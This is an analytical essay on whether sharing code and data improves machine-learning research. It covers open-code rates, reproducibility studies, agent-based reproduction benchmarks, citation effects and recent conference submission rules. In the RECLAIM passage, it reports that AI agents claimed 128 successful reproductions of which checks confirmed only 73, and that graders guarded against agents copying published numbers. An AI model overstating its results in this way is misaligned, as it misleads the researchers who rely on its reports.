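Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Flaws in their method could shift both figures by several points, but could hardly account for a rise that large.

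The two big studies report different levels of code sharing but similar recent changes. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with code grew by about five percentage points a year from 2019 to 2024 in Coakley's data and by about four a year from 2021 to 2024 in Hicsonmez's. In both datasets, the share at ICML grew by about 1.5 points between 2023 and 2024, and the share at ICLR has been almost flat since 2022.

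Only Hicsonmez's group has figures for 2025. They report a marked fall at all five conferences they cover, but their raw counts are more mixed. The table compares 2025 with 2024, except for ICCV, which is held every two years and is therefore compared with 2023.

| Conference and month in 2025 | Training code, earlier year | Training code, 2025 | Training or test code, earlier year | Training or test code, 2025 |
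|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (April) | 49% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| CVPR (June) | 43% | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| ICML (July) | 41% | 39% | 44% | 44% |
| ICCV (October) | 46% | 35% | 48% | 41% |
| NeurIPS (December) | 47% | 36% | 51% | 49% |

Training code became less common at all five conferences, but the share of papers with either kind of code hardly changed at ICLR or ICML.

The largest falls in training code were at the last two conferences of the year, which suggests that some authors hadn't finished uploading their code. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that some authors release part of their code at first and add the rest after other researchers ask for it. Hicsonmez's group collected citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories around the same time, NeurIPS authors had had only about six weeks since the conference. The share of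 NeurIPS links that failed also rose from 25% to 41%, as one would expect if many repositories weren't public yet.

Late uploading is a less convincing explanation for ICLR, whose authors had had about nine months to upload their code. The 2025 NeurIPS figures also look odd because only 54% of the papers with any code had both training and test code, compared with more than 80% at each of the other conferences. The language model may therefore have misread some repositories. Downloading the same repositories again a year later could settle much of this.

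Even if the fall in the percentage is real, the number of papers with training or test code at the four yearly conferences rose from 5,660 in 2024 to 7,324 in 2025, because the conferences accepted many more papers.

### What the repositories contain

Shared code can still be very hard to use. In *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) checked the GitHub repositories linked from ICML papers since 2014, and from ICLR and NeurIPS papers in 2024. They looked for files that software engineers consider it good practice to include.

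Of the repositories from ICML 2024, 95% had a README file, which normally explains what the code does and how to run it. Only about half of ICML repositories had a licence, a share that has hardly changed in a decade. Without a licence, GitHub's terms allow other people only to view the code and copy it within the site.

Only 39.2% of the repositories had one of the two standard files that list the other software a program needs, though authors can create either with a single command. Machine-learning code often depends on particular versions of several libraries, and without the list a newcomer has to work them out by trial and error. About a quarter of the repositories were packaged so that others could install the code like any other library, and few had automated tests to show whether it still worked.

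These checks are crude because they count files without testing whether anything runs, and an author might list the required software somewhere else. Wolter and Veeramacheneni also saw the repositories as they were in 2025, after years in which they may have changed. Their program collected every GitHub link in a paper, so it may have included popular tools written by other people. Such tools tend to be well maintained, so including them would make the authors' own code look better than it is.

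Wolter and Veeramacheneni acknowledge arguments against setting higher standards for research code. Tests of neural networks can be slow and expensive, and the results often vary from run to run. A group that skips tests and documentation can finish its paper sooner than its competitors. If reviewers insisted on polished software, some authors might release no code.

Tidy code can also differ from the method in the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe authors who raise a benchmark score with extra steps, such as combining the answers of several models, but leave those steps out of the public code. They draw on their own experience and don't estimate how often this happens.

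### Did checklists raise sharing?

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and other conferences followed. On these checklists, authors have to state whether they provide their code and data, among other details. Coakley and colleagues tested whether the checklists sped up sharing by fitting one straight line to each conference's yearly sharing rates before its checklist and another to the rates afterwards. If a checklist sped up sharing, the second line should be steeper.

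| Conference | Year introduced | Rise in open code before (points a year) | Rise in open code after (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | 2019 | 4.24 | 5.76 |
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5.04 | 4.91 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4.47 | 4.42 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 4.80 | 5.20 |
| ICLR (optional statement) | 2022 | 4.92 | 0.00 |
| ICML | 2023 | 5.67 | 1.42 |

Sharing sped up when all papers are counted together, but at only one of the five conferences when each is counted separately. The results differ because the first row splits every conference's papers at 2019, when only NeurIPS had a checklist, so its "after" period includes years of rapid growth at conferences that hadn't introduced one yet.

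The researchers made the same comparison for seven items, including the hardware used and how the authors divided their data. Of the 35 combinations of conference and item, 15 improved faster after the checklist, slightly fewer than chance would produce. Hardware was the clear exception. Authors described it increasingly often at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the yearly rise grew from 0.8 to 11.7 points. This may be because checklists work best when authors can comply by adding a sentence.

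These results don't rule out that checklists increased code sharing. If the percentage of authors who share their code were rising by five points a year, and a new checklist immediately added ten points without changing that growth rate, the lines before and after the checklist would be equally steep. The test would then find no effect, despite the ten-point increase. Growth also has to slow eventually, because the percentage can't rise above 100. Some of the lines also rest on very little data; the "after" line for ICML joins just two years.

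The dates may be wrong too. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) mentions that ICML had already adapted the NeurIPS checklist in 2020. If so, the "before" period for ICML includes up to three years with a checklist.

A rise in code sharing after a conference introduces a checklist would also be hard to interpret. The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code, as reported by their authors, rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But NeurIPS introduced its checklist alongside a policy that expected authors to release code and a challenge in which other people tried to reproduce papers. ICML reached 67% that year with a policy that encouraged sharing but no checklist, so the checklist probably wasn't the main cause of the rise at NeurIPS. In language processing, Magnusson and colleagues found that authors reported more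 details, such as hyperparameters, after a checklist was introduced. This was also a before-and-after comparison, and only 46% of those submissions claimed to share code.

A conference could get a clearer answer by giving the checklist to a random half of its authors. Comparing conferences that adopted checklists in different years would also help, but many authors submit to several of them and may carry habits from one to the next.

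### Why authors withhold code and data

Lack of time is the best-documented reason for not sharing code, and respondents to Stodden's survey gave it most often. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) links this to publication pressure, since an author who must start the next paper has little time to tidy the code for the last one. Hicsonmez and colleagues do not accept this excuse and argue that if the code is messy, the results may be unreliable. That is sometimes true, but many messy programs give correct results.

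Code can also go unreleased because the person who wrote it has left. Students and interns often leave before anyone has prepared their code for others to use. Hicsonmez and colleagues think laboratories should treat this preparation as part of the job.

*"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* suggests that researchers who have paid for new data may keep it from competitors until they have published as many papers from it as they can, especially early in their careers. This would be a direct effect of rewarding paper counts, but the researchers weren't asked about their motives in that study. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) raises the possibility that authors fear other people will find mistakes in their code.

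Privacy is a good reason to withhold medical or financial records, but it can't explain most missing code. Coakley and colleagues found that 27% of experimental papers in 2024 used open data without sharing code. Safety concerns apply to even fewer papers. Seo and colleagues give the example of research on jailbreaking (getting around an AI model's safeguards), where working code could help attackers. Withholding the code may offer less protection than it used to, because their own system writes a repository from a paper for about $0.90.

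Companies may withhold code for legal reasons or to keep an advantage over competitors. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that withholding code achieves little, because competitors can rebuild a properly explained method after a short delay, and a paper that doesn't explain its method properly has little scientific value. But a short delay can be worth a lot of money in a fast-moving industry, and Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives the original authors a head start on their next paper.

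Authors may also doubt that reviewers will reward them for sharing code. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers who had access to code looked at it in only 43% of cases. Submissions with code got higher scores on average, but this may be because careful groups both write better papers and share more.

### Papers with and without company authors

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, of which 69 had public code. Among papers with only academic authors, 81% shared code. After adjusting for the year and the number of authors, the study estimated that the odds of sharing code (the chance of sharing divided by the chance of not sharing) were 22% as high for all-company papers as for all-academic ones. This implies that about 49% of all-company papers would share code. Because the sample is small, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere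 from 5% to 90%.

Coakley and colleagues also found that academic papers shared code openly more often than company papers at nearly every conference from 2022 to 2024. They found no systematic difference between the two groups when they combined all seven kinds of information, because company papers more often described other things, such as how the authors had divided their data.

The two studies also define company papers differently. Coakley's group counts a paper as a company paper even if it has only one company employee among nine academics. Such papers probably follow the university laboratory's usual practice, which makes any difference between companies and universities look smaller.

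Pineau and colleagues found that company authors often left code out of their first submission and added it after acceptance. A study of submissions would therefore make companies appear to share less code than a study of published papers would.

Studies of published papers also miss the work that companies keep to themselves. The share of papers with a company author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly the research they are happy to share. If so, companies' conference papers could become more open even as their most valuable work becomes more secret. Developers keep the training code for most notable models secret, which fits that explanation.

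## Does sharing code and data speed up later research?

Shared code and data can speed up later research by saving researchers work. They can rerun a program to check a result they doubt, or start from a working version of a method they want to improve. But the rise in sharing has helped only if researchers make more progress with the shared files than they would with the paper alone.

### Repeating 22 well-known papers

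Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tested this by trying to repeat other people's experiments. They picked the ten most-cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight of the 30 because they couldn't get the data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours of focused work on each of the other 22 and didn't contact the original authors. If the original authors had shared code, the team ran it and filled in any missing parts. Otherwise, the team wrote its own program from the paper's description.

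They counted a paper as at least partly reproduced if one or more of the experiments they finished gave the original result or led to the same conclusion.

| What the authors shared | Papers tried | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result | Share at least partly reproduced (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 86% (49–97%) |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 33% (15–58%) |

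With so few papers, the true success rates could lie almost anywhere in those intervals, which overlap. If code made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The study is decent evidence that code helps, but it can't show whether code raises the success rate by ten percentage points or seventy.

"Fully reproduced" means only that every experiment the team finished agreed with the original, and in one case the team had finished just one experiment out of ten. Another paper, which had no code, counts as partly reproduced although seven of its eight finished experiments failed.

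The team's recorded working time averaged about 25 hours for papers with code and 35 for the others. These averages are only a rough guide to speed, because the team recorded the full 40 hours whenever they gave up on a paper they couldn't finish in time.

Unclear data was a bigger problem than untidy code. In five studies, the dataset the team found online didn't match the paper's description, and in four the authors hadn't explained how they divided the data for training and testing. The team couldn't reproduce any of these papers. Poorly documented or incomplete code rarely prevented the team from reproducing a paper, as long as they could read it.

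### Where the estimate of 64% comes from

The 22 papers have had a large influence on a much bigger claim. Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of experimental AI papers from 2024 are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They didn't rerun any of them. They took the share of papers with both open code and open data (64%, by coincidence) and the share with open data only (27%), and multiplied each by the matching success rate from Gundersen's study:

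0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The other 9% of papers used private data and add nothing to the total, although some of their results may hold up.

Coakley and colleagues describe the result as an inference from documentation. They assume that the two success rates apply to every conference and every year, so the estimate can rise only when more papers share code or use open data. A link to an empty repository raises it as much as a link to a working program. The estimate is also uncertain because the sample is small. For 2024, it would be 35% if both success rates were at the bottom of their 95% intervals and 78% if both were at the top.

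A more direct test took place in the summer of 2026, when 1,221 people used AI coding agents (programs that write and run code on their own) to check papers from that year's ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they examined 2,226 papers, verified at least one claim in 51% of them, and fully reproduced only 266 (12%). The 51% figure is closer to what Gundersen's team counted as success, and it isn't far below 64%. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so some failures probably came from the people or agents doing the checking.

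### What clear writing can replace

If a paper explains its method well enough, other people can write the code themselves. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports on attempts to do this for 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff avoided looking at the original code and counted an attempt as successful if the new program confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. By that standard, 162 attempts (63.5%) succeeded.

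That is nearly twice the success rate that Gundersen's team had on papers without code, but Raff had several advantages. He had no 40-hour limit, and one success took four and a half years of occasional work. He also chose many of the methods for a software library and already knew the area well. Some methods were so widely used that lecture notes could fill in gaps in the papers.

The best predictor of whether a paper was reproducible was how many times Raff had to read it before finishing a first complete version of the program. All 45 papers that needed only one reading were reproducible. This is partly circular, since a simple method takes fewer readings however well the paper is written. Still, papers that specified their hyperparameters were reproducible more often, and those with more equations per page less often. The papers that were hardest to follow were also several pages shorter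 on average, which suggests that page limits lead authors to leave out details that readers need.

Authors' answers to questions may help even more. Raff sent questions about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Authors who know that their method works may be more willing to reply, so their help may explain only part of the difference.

Raff tried to reproduce papers without using their released code, and those with code weren't significantly easier to reproduce than those without. This doesn't show that code is useless, since Raff never used it. If anything, it strengthens Gundersen's result by weakening another explanation for it, that careful authors both share code and do more reliable work. If that were the reason, papers with released code should have been easier for Raff to reproduce even without using the code.

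A clearly written paper can therefore make up for a good deal of missing code, but not for a private dataset or a lack of computing power. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, despite having access to one. Writing a new program also tests whether the method works as the paper describes it, while rerunning the original program repeats any mistakes in it.

### Can AI agents rebuild what authors withhold?

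If AI agents could turn any paper into working code, it would matter much less whether authors released their own. Early agents were far from able to do this. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked agents to replicate 20 ICML papers from scratch, and the best agent earned about 21% of the available marks.

Seo and colleagues built an AI system that writes code from papers. Of the people who judged the resulting repositories, some of whom had written the original papers, 92% called them helpful. When a program crashed, fixing it meant changing an average of 0.81% of the lines, but a program that runs may still not reproduce the paper's result.

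*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test so far. It took one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, usually from the least resource-intensive experiment that supported the main claim. To see whether AI agents could reproduce the result, the researchers gave four of them the paper, whatever its authors had released, and enough computing time. A separate language model then checked the records of each run, so an agent couldn't pass by copying the published number.

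| What the authors had released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code, but the data were public | 15% |

The papers in the three groups differ in other ways, so missing code may not explain the whole gap, but the agents' mistakes suggest that it explains part of it. When the agents had to write the method themselves, they often ran it without first checking any part against the numbers in the paper, even though failed attempts used an average of only 29% of the allowed computing time.

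These figures probably understate what the best agents can now do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with Faraday, an agent they trained to direct OpenAI's coding agent. Each agent had an hour to rebuild a results figure from a paper's text, at a smaller scale if necessary. Faraday beat both models on 73% of machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from papers that applied AI to other sciences, a type it hadn't trained on.

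Falck and colleagues think replication is hard for agents partly because a paper leaves out much of the research behind it, so the agent has to work out the missing details. Training seems to improve this skill, but their scores measure how faithful each attempt was, not the share of papers whose full results an agent could reproduce.

Having an agent rebuild a single result is already cheap. An average run in RECLAIM cost about $12. Agents succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts without code, so each success cost about $124, far less than a week of a researcher's time. But someone still has to find out which attempts succeeded. The agents reported 128 successes across all three groups, of which the checks confirmed 73. When an agent fails, its user also can't tell whether the paper or the agent is at fault.

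Reproducing a whole paper costs much more. SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago professor, used agents to check the 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for talks. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a median cost of about $8,900 per paper, with 17 papers above $100,000. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and only eight of those papers had more than 80% of their claims confirmed. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the total as 92 reproduced papers, apparently because it counts only papers with at least five checkable claims.

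Some errors can be found only when authors share their files. One paper in SAI's audit reported a method that trained just 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% of the released model's parameters had been trained. An agent working from the text would have built the version described and missed the discrepancy. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to compare 87 papers with their code and found 609 discrepancies. Researchers checked 120 of them and judged only 10% to be wrong or trivial.

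AI agents may make shared code more valuable, even as they make missing code easier to replace. Several economics journals publish the code and data behind their articles. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI system on 4,452 of these code and data packages. It made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles and produced a new extension of the analysis in 923. The extensions aren't necessarily discoveries, but without the shared code and data, the system would have had to rebuild the analyses first.

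### Do papers with code get more citations?

Citations roughly measure how much later research builds on a paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code at five leading conferences averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it. In *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023) compared NeurIPS papers from the same year, so that older papers didn't have an advantage. From 2016 to 2021, the median paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without it. The most-cited 1% of papers from 2016 to 2020 all came with code.

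Neither study shows that the code attracted the citations. Suppose 100 papers come from famous laboratories and average 40 citations each, while 100 come from other groups and average 10. If 80 papers from the first group and 30 from the second share code, papers with code will average about 32 citations and those without about 17. Sharing code would seem to nearly double citations even if it had no effect.

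Other explanations are possible. Researchers with a popular paper get more requests for its code and have more reason to tidy it up. Theoretical papers often have no code to share and may attract fewer citations for unrelated reasons.

Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Sharing Research Data, Code, and Preprints*, tried to remove such differences. They examined about 122,000 articles, most from the open-access publisher PLOS, and adjusted for the authors' earlier citation records, the research field, the date and the number of authors and references. Articles with data in a public repository had 4.3% more citations, and those with a preprint had 20.2% more. Sharing code had no significant effect overall or in any single field, including computing.

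In the model, the terms that apply to code posted online add up to about 1% fewer citations than for articles without code, so the lack of an effect doesn't seem to be due only to imprecise estimates.

But the result may not apply to machine-learning conferences. Most of the articles were biomedical, and only 12% shared code. A biologist may use a program once to analyse data, whereas a machine-learning researcher often releases the method itself, which others can run, modify and compare with their own. Colavizza and colleagues also suggest that users may cite the code directly instead of the paper. The twofold difference at the conferences is therefore probably too large to be caused by sharing code alone, but the PLOS study doesn't show that sharing code has no effect there.

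Open data may matter more than open code. In *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers*, Heller, Rickman and colleagues (2019) examined 500 machine-learning papers from a medical-imaging conference. Papers that used public data had 61% more citations a year than those that used only private data (95% interval: 28% to 110%). The researchers adjusted for whether a paper had open code and was free to read, but not for its authors' reputations.

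The same study shows that citation counts can miss reuse. Of the 218 papers that used an existing public dataset, 47 mentioned at least one such dataset only by name or in a footnote instead of citing it properly. The people who released those datasets got no citations for this reuse, which weakens their incentive to release another.

### When biologists gained or lost access

To separate the effect of sharing from the effect of the work's quality, researchers need cases in which access changed but the work stayed the same. Economists have found several in biology.

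Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied biological resource centres, which store living cells and microbes, check their identity and send samples to other laboratories. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), they looked at collections that moved to a major American centre for reasons that had little to do with any one paper. They compared citations to the papers associated with these materials before and after the move, using similar papers as controls. The increase in citations ranged from a little over half to more than a doubling, depending on the method.

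In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams studied the restrictions that the company Celera placed on its human genome data. Celera was sequencing the genome at the same time as a public project. It charged companies for its data and limited what anyone could pass on, but the restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, which took two years at most. Williams found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20% to 30%, and that work on those genes didn't fully catch up after the data became free.

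Fiona Murray and colleagues studied how access to engineered mice affected later research in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016). DuPont held patents on important ways of engineering mice and placed conditions on the use of those mice. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that made them easier for academics to use. Citations to papers about the affected mice then rose by roughly a fifth compared with papers about other mice. Much of the growth came from researchers who hadn't worked with the mice before, and they took the research in new directions. This suggests that openness can increase both the amount and the variety of research.

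These studies are much better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons of papers with and without code, but they are about biology, and two differences suggest that releasing machine-learning code would have a smaller effect. A biologist who needs a particular gene can't substitute another, while a machine-learning researcher can often choose a different method or rewrite the missing program. A resource centre also guarantees that a sample is genuine, and few code repositories offer anything similar.

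Not every restriction does harm. In a later study of gene patents, Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had no clear average effect on later research. The harm probably depends on how much a restriction hinders researchers' work, so an incomplete repository may do less damage than a secret dataset.

The biology studies also measure how much research moved towards or away from particular materials. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead. Suppose missing code reduced later work on a paper by 25%, in line with Williams's estimate, and 31% of experimental papers lacked open code. The field would have about 8% less follow-on research if the lost work never happened, but would lose nothing if the researchers built equally useful work on other papers. The true loss probably lies in between,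 since some people would settle for a less promising method because its code was available.

### A few repositories get most of the use

An average effect would also hide large differences between repositories. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted how often developers acknowledged building their repository on another one. Among repositories acknowledged at least once, the top 20% received 81.5% of the acknowledgements, which is about 18 times as many per repository as the rest received. The concentration would probably be even greater if the calculation included repositories that nobody acknowledged.

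This uneven reuse changes the earlier example of an author who spends 40 hours preparing code that saves ten other groups 20 hours each. If repositories averaged ten reuses and followed the same 80/20 pattern, those in the top fifth would average about 41 reuses and save more than 800 hours each. The rest would average between two and three reuses and save about 46 hours each, barely more than the 40 hours of preparation. Authors can't easily predict which group their code will fall into. The case for preparing all code to a high standard is therefore weaker than it would be if every repository were reused ten times, although posting untidy code takes much less time and may still help someone.

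Many of the most often acknowledged repositories contain foundation models whose developers released the weights but not always the training code or data. Other researchers can adapt these models to new tasks using only the weights, but without both the training code and the data they can't change one part of the training and rerun it, which is often how they would find out why a model works.

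## Have limits, fees and new rules changed what researchers do?

In the two-laboratory example, both laboratories would stop overpublishing if they lost more than two points each for the extra papers. Conferences and journals have recently tried to make extra papers less rewarding through submission limits, fees, interviews and penalties for bad reviewing. If incentives matter as much as critics say, researchers should behave differently under the new rules.

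Year-to-year comparisons can't show whether the reforms changed what researchers do, because AI tools were changing how quickly people could write papers at the same time. Of the recent reforms, only ICML's rules on the use of AI in reviewing came with a randomised experiment.

### ICLR's two limits

For its 2027 conference, ICLR let each author submit at most 20 papers, and at most one paper on which no author was qualified to review. To qualify, a researcher needed at least one accepted paper at any of about 25 listed conferences and journals. ICLR warned that if authors were still over a limit at the final deadline, it would reject their papers at random until they were within it.

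The chairs explained their reasons using data from 2026. About 20% of that year's submissions had no qualified reviewer among the authors, and in about 40% of those cases the authors had submitted several such papers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of this group and accepted the others at about half the usual rate, though the chairs stress that many were excellent. (A quarter of the group would be nearly 1,000 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported for the whole conference, so the chairs may have counted from a larger total.)

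Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers. None of them had more than 20 accepted, and many had unusually low acceptance rates. The chairs included this limit partly to stop established researchers from adding their names to newcomers' papers on a large scale.

Neither limit could have removed many papers directly. In 2026 about 1,560 papers, or 8% of submissions, came from authors with several papers that lacked a qualified reviewer, and the new rule would have let each author keep one. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) reports that the most prolific author at ICLR 2025 appeared on 42 submissions and the 25th most prolific on 21. If the counts fell evenly from 42 to 21, these 25 authors exceeded the 20-paper limit by about 290 papers in total, or 2.5% of submissions.

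Submissions to ICLR then nearly tripled, from 19,525 to about 56,000 by the unofficial count. The limits may still have kept some papers out, since ICLR might have received the same number without them or thousands more. The chairs had adopted the limits because they expected a surge, so submissions would have risen even if the limits had worked as intended.

Other conferences provide only a rough comparison. According to STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% in a year. ICLR grew much faster, but its field also has far more newcomers.

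Researchers could learn more from individual authors, since ICLR publishes the names on every submission after its decisions. They could compare people who submitted several papers in 2026 without a qualified reviewer with similar newcomers who submitted only one, whom the rule hardly affected. If the first group submitted fewer papers in 2027, the rule probably worked. If they submitted just as many but added a qualified co-author, the rule mostly changed the author lists.

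The chairs acknowledge that the limits encourage such "gift authorships". An author on three or more papers must review at least six, so a qualified researcher could add their name to 20 papers, which would need about 60 reviews, and write only six. The chairs also expect the limits to hurt some interdisciplinary researchers, whose earlier work appeared outside the listed venues, and junior researchers resubmitting good papers after bad reviews.

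Zhong argues that limits on submissions per author bring only "marginal relief" because teams will drop a busy co-author's name and submit the paper anyway. At ICLR 2025, nobody was first author of more than seven submissions, but one person was last author of 34. In machine learning the last author is usually the head of the group, so the people who exceed a limit rarely do most of the work on their papers. Zhong has no direct evidence that teams drop names, but the explanation is plausible.

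CVPR, the computer-vision conference, has limited each author to 25 papers since 2026 and is adding a version of ICLR's one-paper limit for 2027. As more conferences copy these limits, researchers will have fewer conferences without them to use for comparison.

### IJCAI's $100 fee

IJCAI, a general AI conference that merged with its European counterpart for 2026, introduced a fee instead. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) charged $100 for each submission but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on any other submission. The organisers hoped this would encourage quality over quantity and promised to spend the money on supporting reviewers.

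Under this exemption, an author with one paper pays nothing, but adding a second ends the exemption for the first, so the two together cost $200. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, describes a milder rule, with charges starting at the second paper.

A $100 fee is far less than the cost of the research behind a paper. Four months of a student's time costs about $12,000 at the stipend rate of the National Science Foundation's fellowship. The fee is unlikely to stop someone from submitting a paper after that much work, but it might discourage people from resubmitting a weak paper or submitting one that an AI tool wrote in an afternoon.

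At the closing session, program chair Diego Calvanese reported that 40% of submissions had qualified for the exemption, up from 25% in earlier years. 雷峰网 attributes the increase to the fee. It also reports that no corresponding author had more than four papers accepted, whereas leading researchers previously often had eight or more. These two counts may not be comparable, because the earlier one may include researchers who weren't corresponding authors.

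The exempt share can't have risen to 40% just because authors held papers back. If 25 of a conference's 100 submissions were exempt, authors would have to withhold half of the other 75 to raise the exempt share to 40%, which would cut the total by more than a third. IJCAI received about 5,400 main-track papers in 2025, so its total would have fallen to about 3,400. But Chinese authors alone submitted more than 4,000 papers in 2026. They accounted for over 60% of submissions, and their acceptance figures imply a total of up to about 6,800.

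Teams may have dropped senior authors' names to qualify for the fee exemption, or more newcomers may have submitted a single paper. Some authors may also have withheld papers while others submitted more. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the same people's submissions to IJCAI and to a similar conference without a fee.

### Five papers and a video

The problem is somewhat different in theoretical computer science, where AI tools now help people solve important open questions without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. The resulting paper may be correct even though its authors can't explain it or answer questions at the conference.

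For 2027, STOC limited each author to five submissions, required a video in which at least one author explains the work, and made submissions public under the authors' names. The organisers expect making submissions public to discourage people from submitting unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI freely but should disclose how they used it.

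STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. Its committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, and possibly many more without new rules. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665, so submissions roughly doubled despite the limits and slightly exceeded the forecast. Because the forecast was a rough guess, it is weak evidence of how many papers the rules kept out.

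The video requirement probably affects more people than the five-paper limit, since everyone has to make a video. But an author can read out an explanation written by an AI tool, and nobody can interrupt with a question. The organisers call the policies experiments, but they introduced all of them for everyone at once, so it will be hard to tell which ones worked.

### Asking authors about their own papers

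*AI代写论文露馅？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the editors-in-chief of the journal TMLR, picked ten papers heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to a meeting. He asked them what problem their paper addressed, what its symbols meant and where the text supported the abstract's claims, then moved on to technical details.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Authors withdrew, declined or didn't turn up | 3 |
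| Authors couldn't answer basic questions | 3 |
| Authors understood the general idea but struggled with details | 3 |
| Authors answered every question | 1 |

The three papers whose authors failed the basic questions each had a single author. After failing in the meeting, two people emailed answers that the AI detector Pangram classed as entirely AI-written. Even the paper whose authors answered every question had a major error in one of its main claims. Shah rejected it but let its authors resubmit a corrected version.

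The trial shows that some people submit papers they don't understand, but it doesn't show how common this is, because Shah chose only papers that the journal already considered poor. Shah also spent 20 to 25 hours handling eight papers.

Shah and three colleagues have since built greCAPTCHA, an automated system that writes questions about a paper for its authors to answer under supervision. In a trial, 31 researchers answered questions about one of their own papers and one they didn't know. A test on a researcher's own paper would score higher than a test on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. One participant had an AI tool explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3 on it and 51 on their own.

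But even at its best setting, the system misjudged about 20% of cases. Suppose it fails a fifth of genuine authors and catches four-fifths of those who don't understand their papers. If 10 of every 100 authors don't understand theirs, the system will fail 26 people, 18 of them genuine. If 50 don't, it will fail 50 people, 10 of them genuine. Testing only suspicious papers is therefore much safer than testing everyone. Some participants also complained about rigid marking and questions on parts their co-authors had written, or worried that the test would favour fluent English speakers.

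From January 2027, TMLR will use greCAPTCHA on a subset of submissions before sending them to reviewers. According to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), every author will also have to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits into their wider research plans. The journal will publish these statements. The editors hope the requirement will encourage authors to pursue a long-term goal instead of writing one paper after another, but they won't enforce it strictly, and an AI tool can easily write a plausible statement.

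The journal has also limited yearly submissions since July 2026. Over the previous year, its submissions had tripled and those with a single author had increased 13-fold. A researcher who submits only single-author papers may now submit two a year, while one whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. If TMLR instead counted an equal share of each paper against each author's limit, nine people could put all their names on 18 papers a year, so adding names would be an easy way around the limit.

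TMLR gives active reviewers double the quota. It can therefore test a reward as well as a limit, by checking whether authors near their quota start volunteering to review.

### What reviewers did under a ban

ICML 2026 offers the best evidence on whether researchers follow a rule that is hard to enforce. Its organisers banned some reviewers from using language models. Other reviewers could use the models to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work. Authors could require the ban for reviews of their papers.

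Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the experiment on papers, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved 1,686 to the ban. In the experiment on reviewers, they took those willing to follow either policy and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use. The first three rows below come from the experiment on papers, and the last comes from a sample of 1,000 reviews in the experiment on reviewers.

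| | Ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (out of 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of reviews (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written | 48.2% | 35.4% |

The ban changed how reviewers worked but barely affected scores or decisions. Because the organisers assigned the policy at random, other differences between reviewers are unlikely to explain the 13-point gap in human-written reviews.

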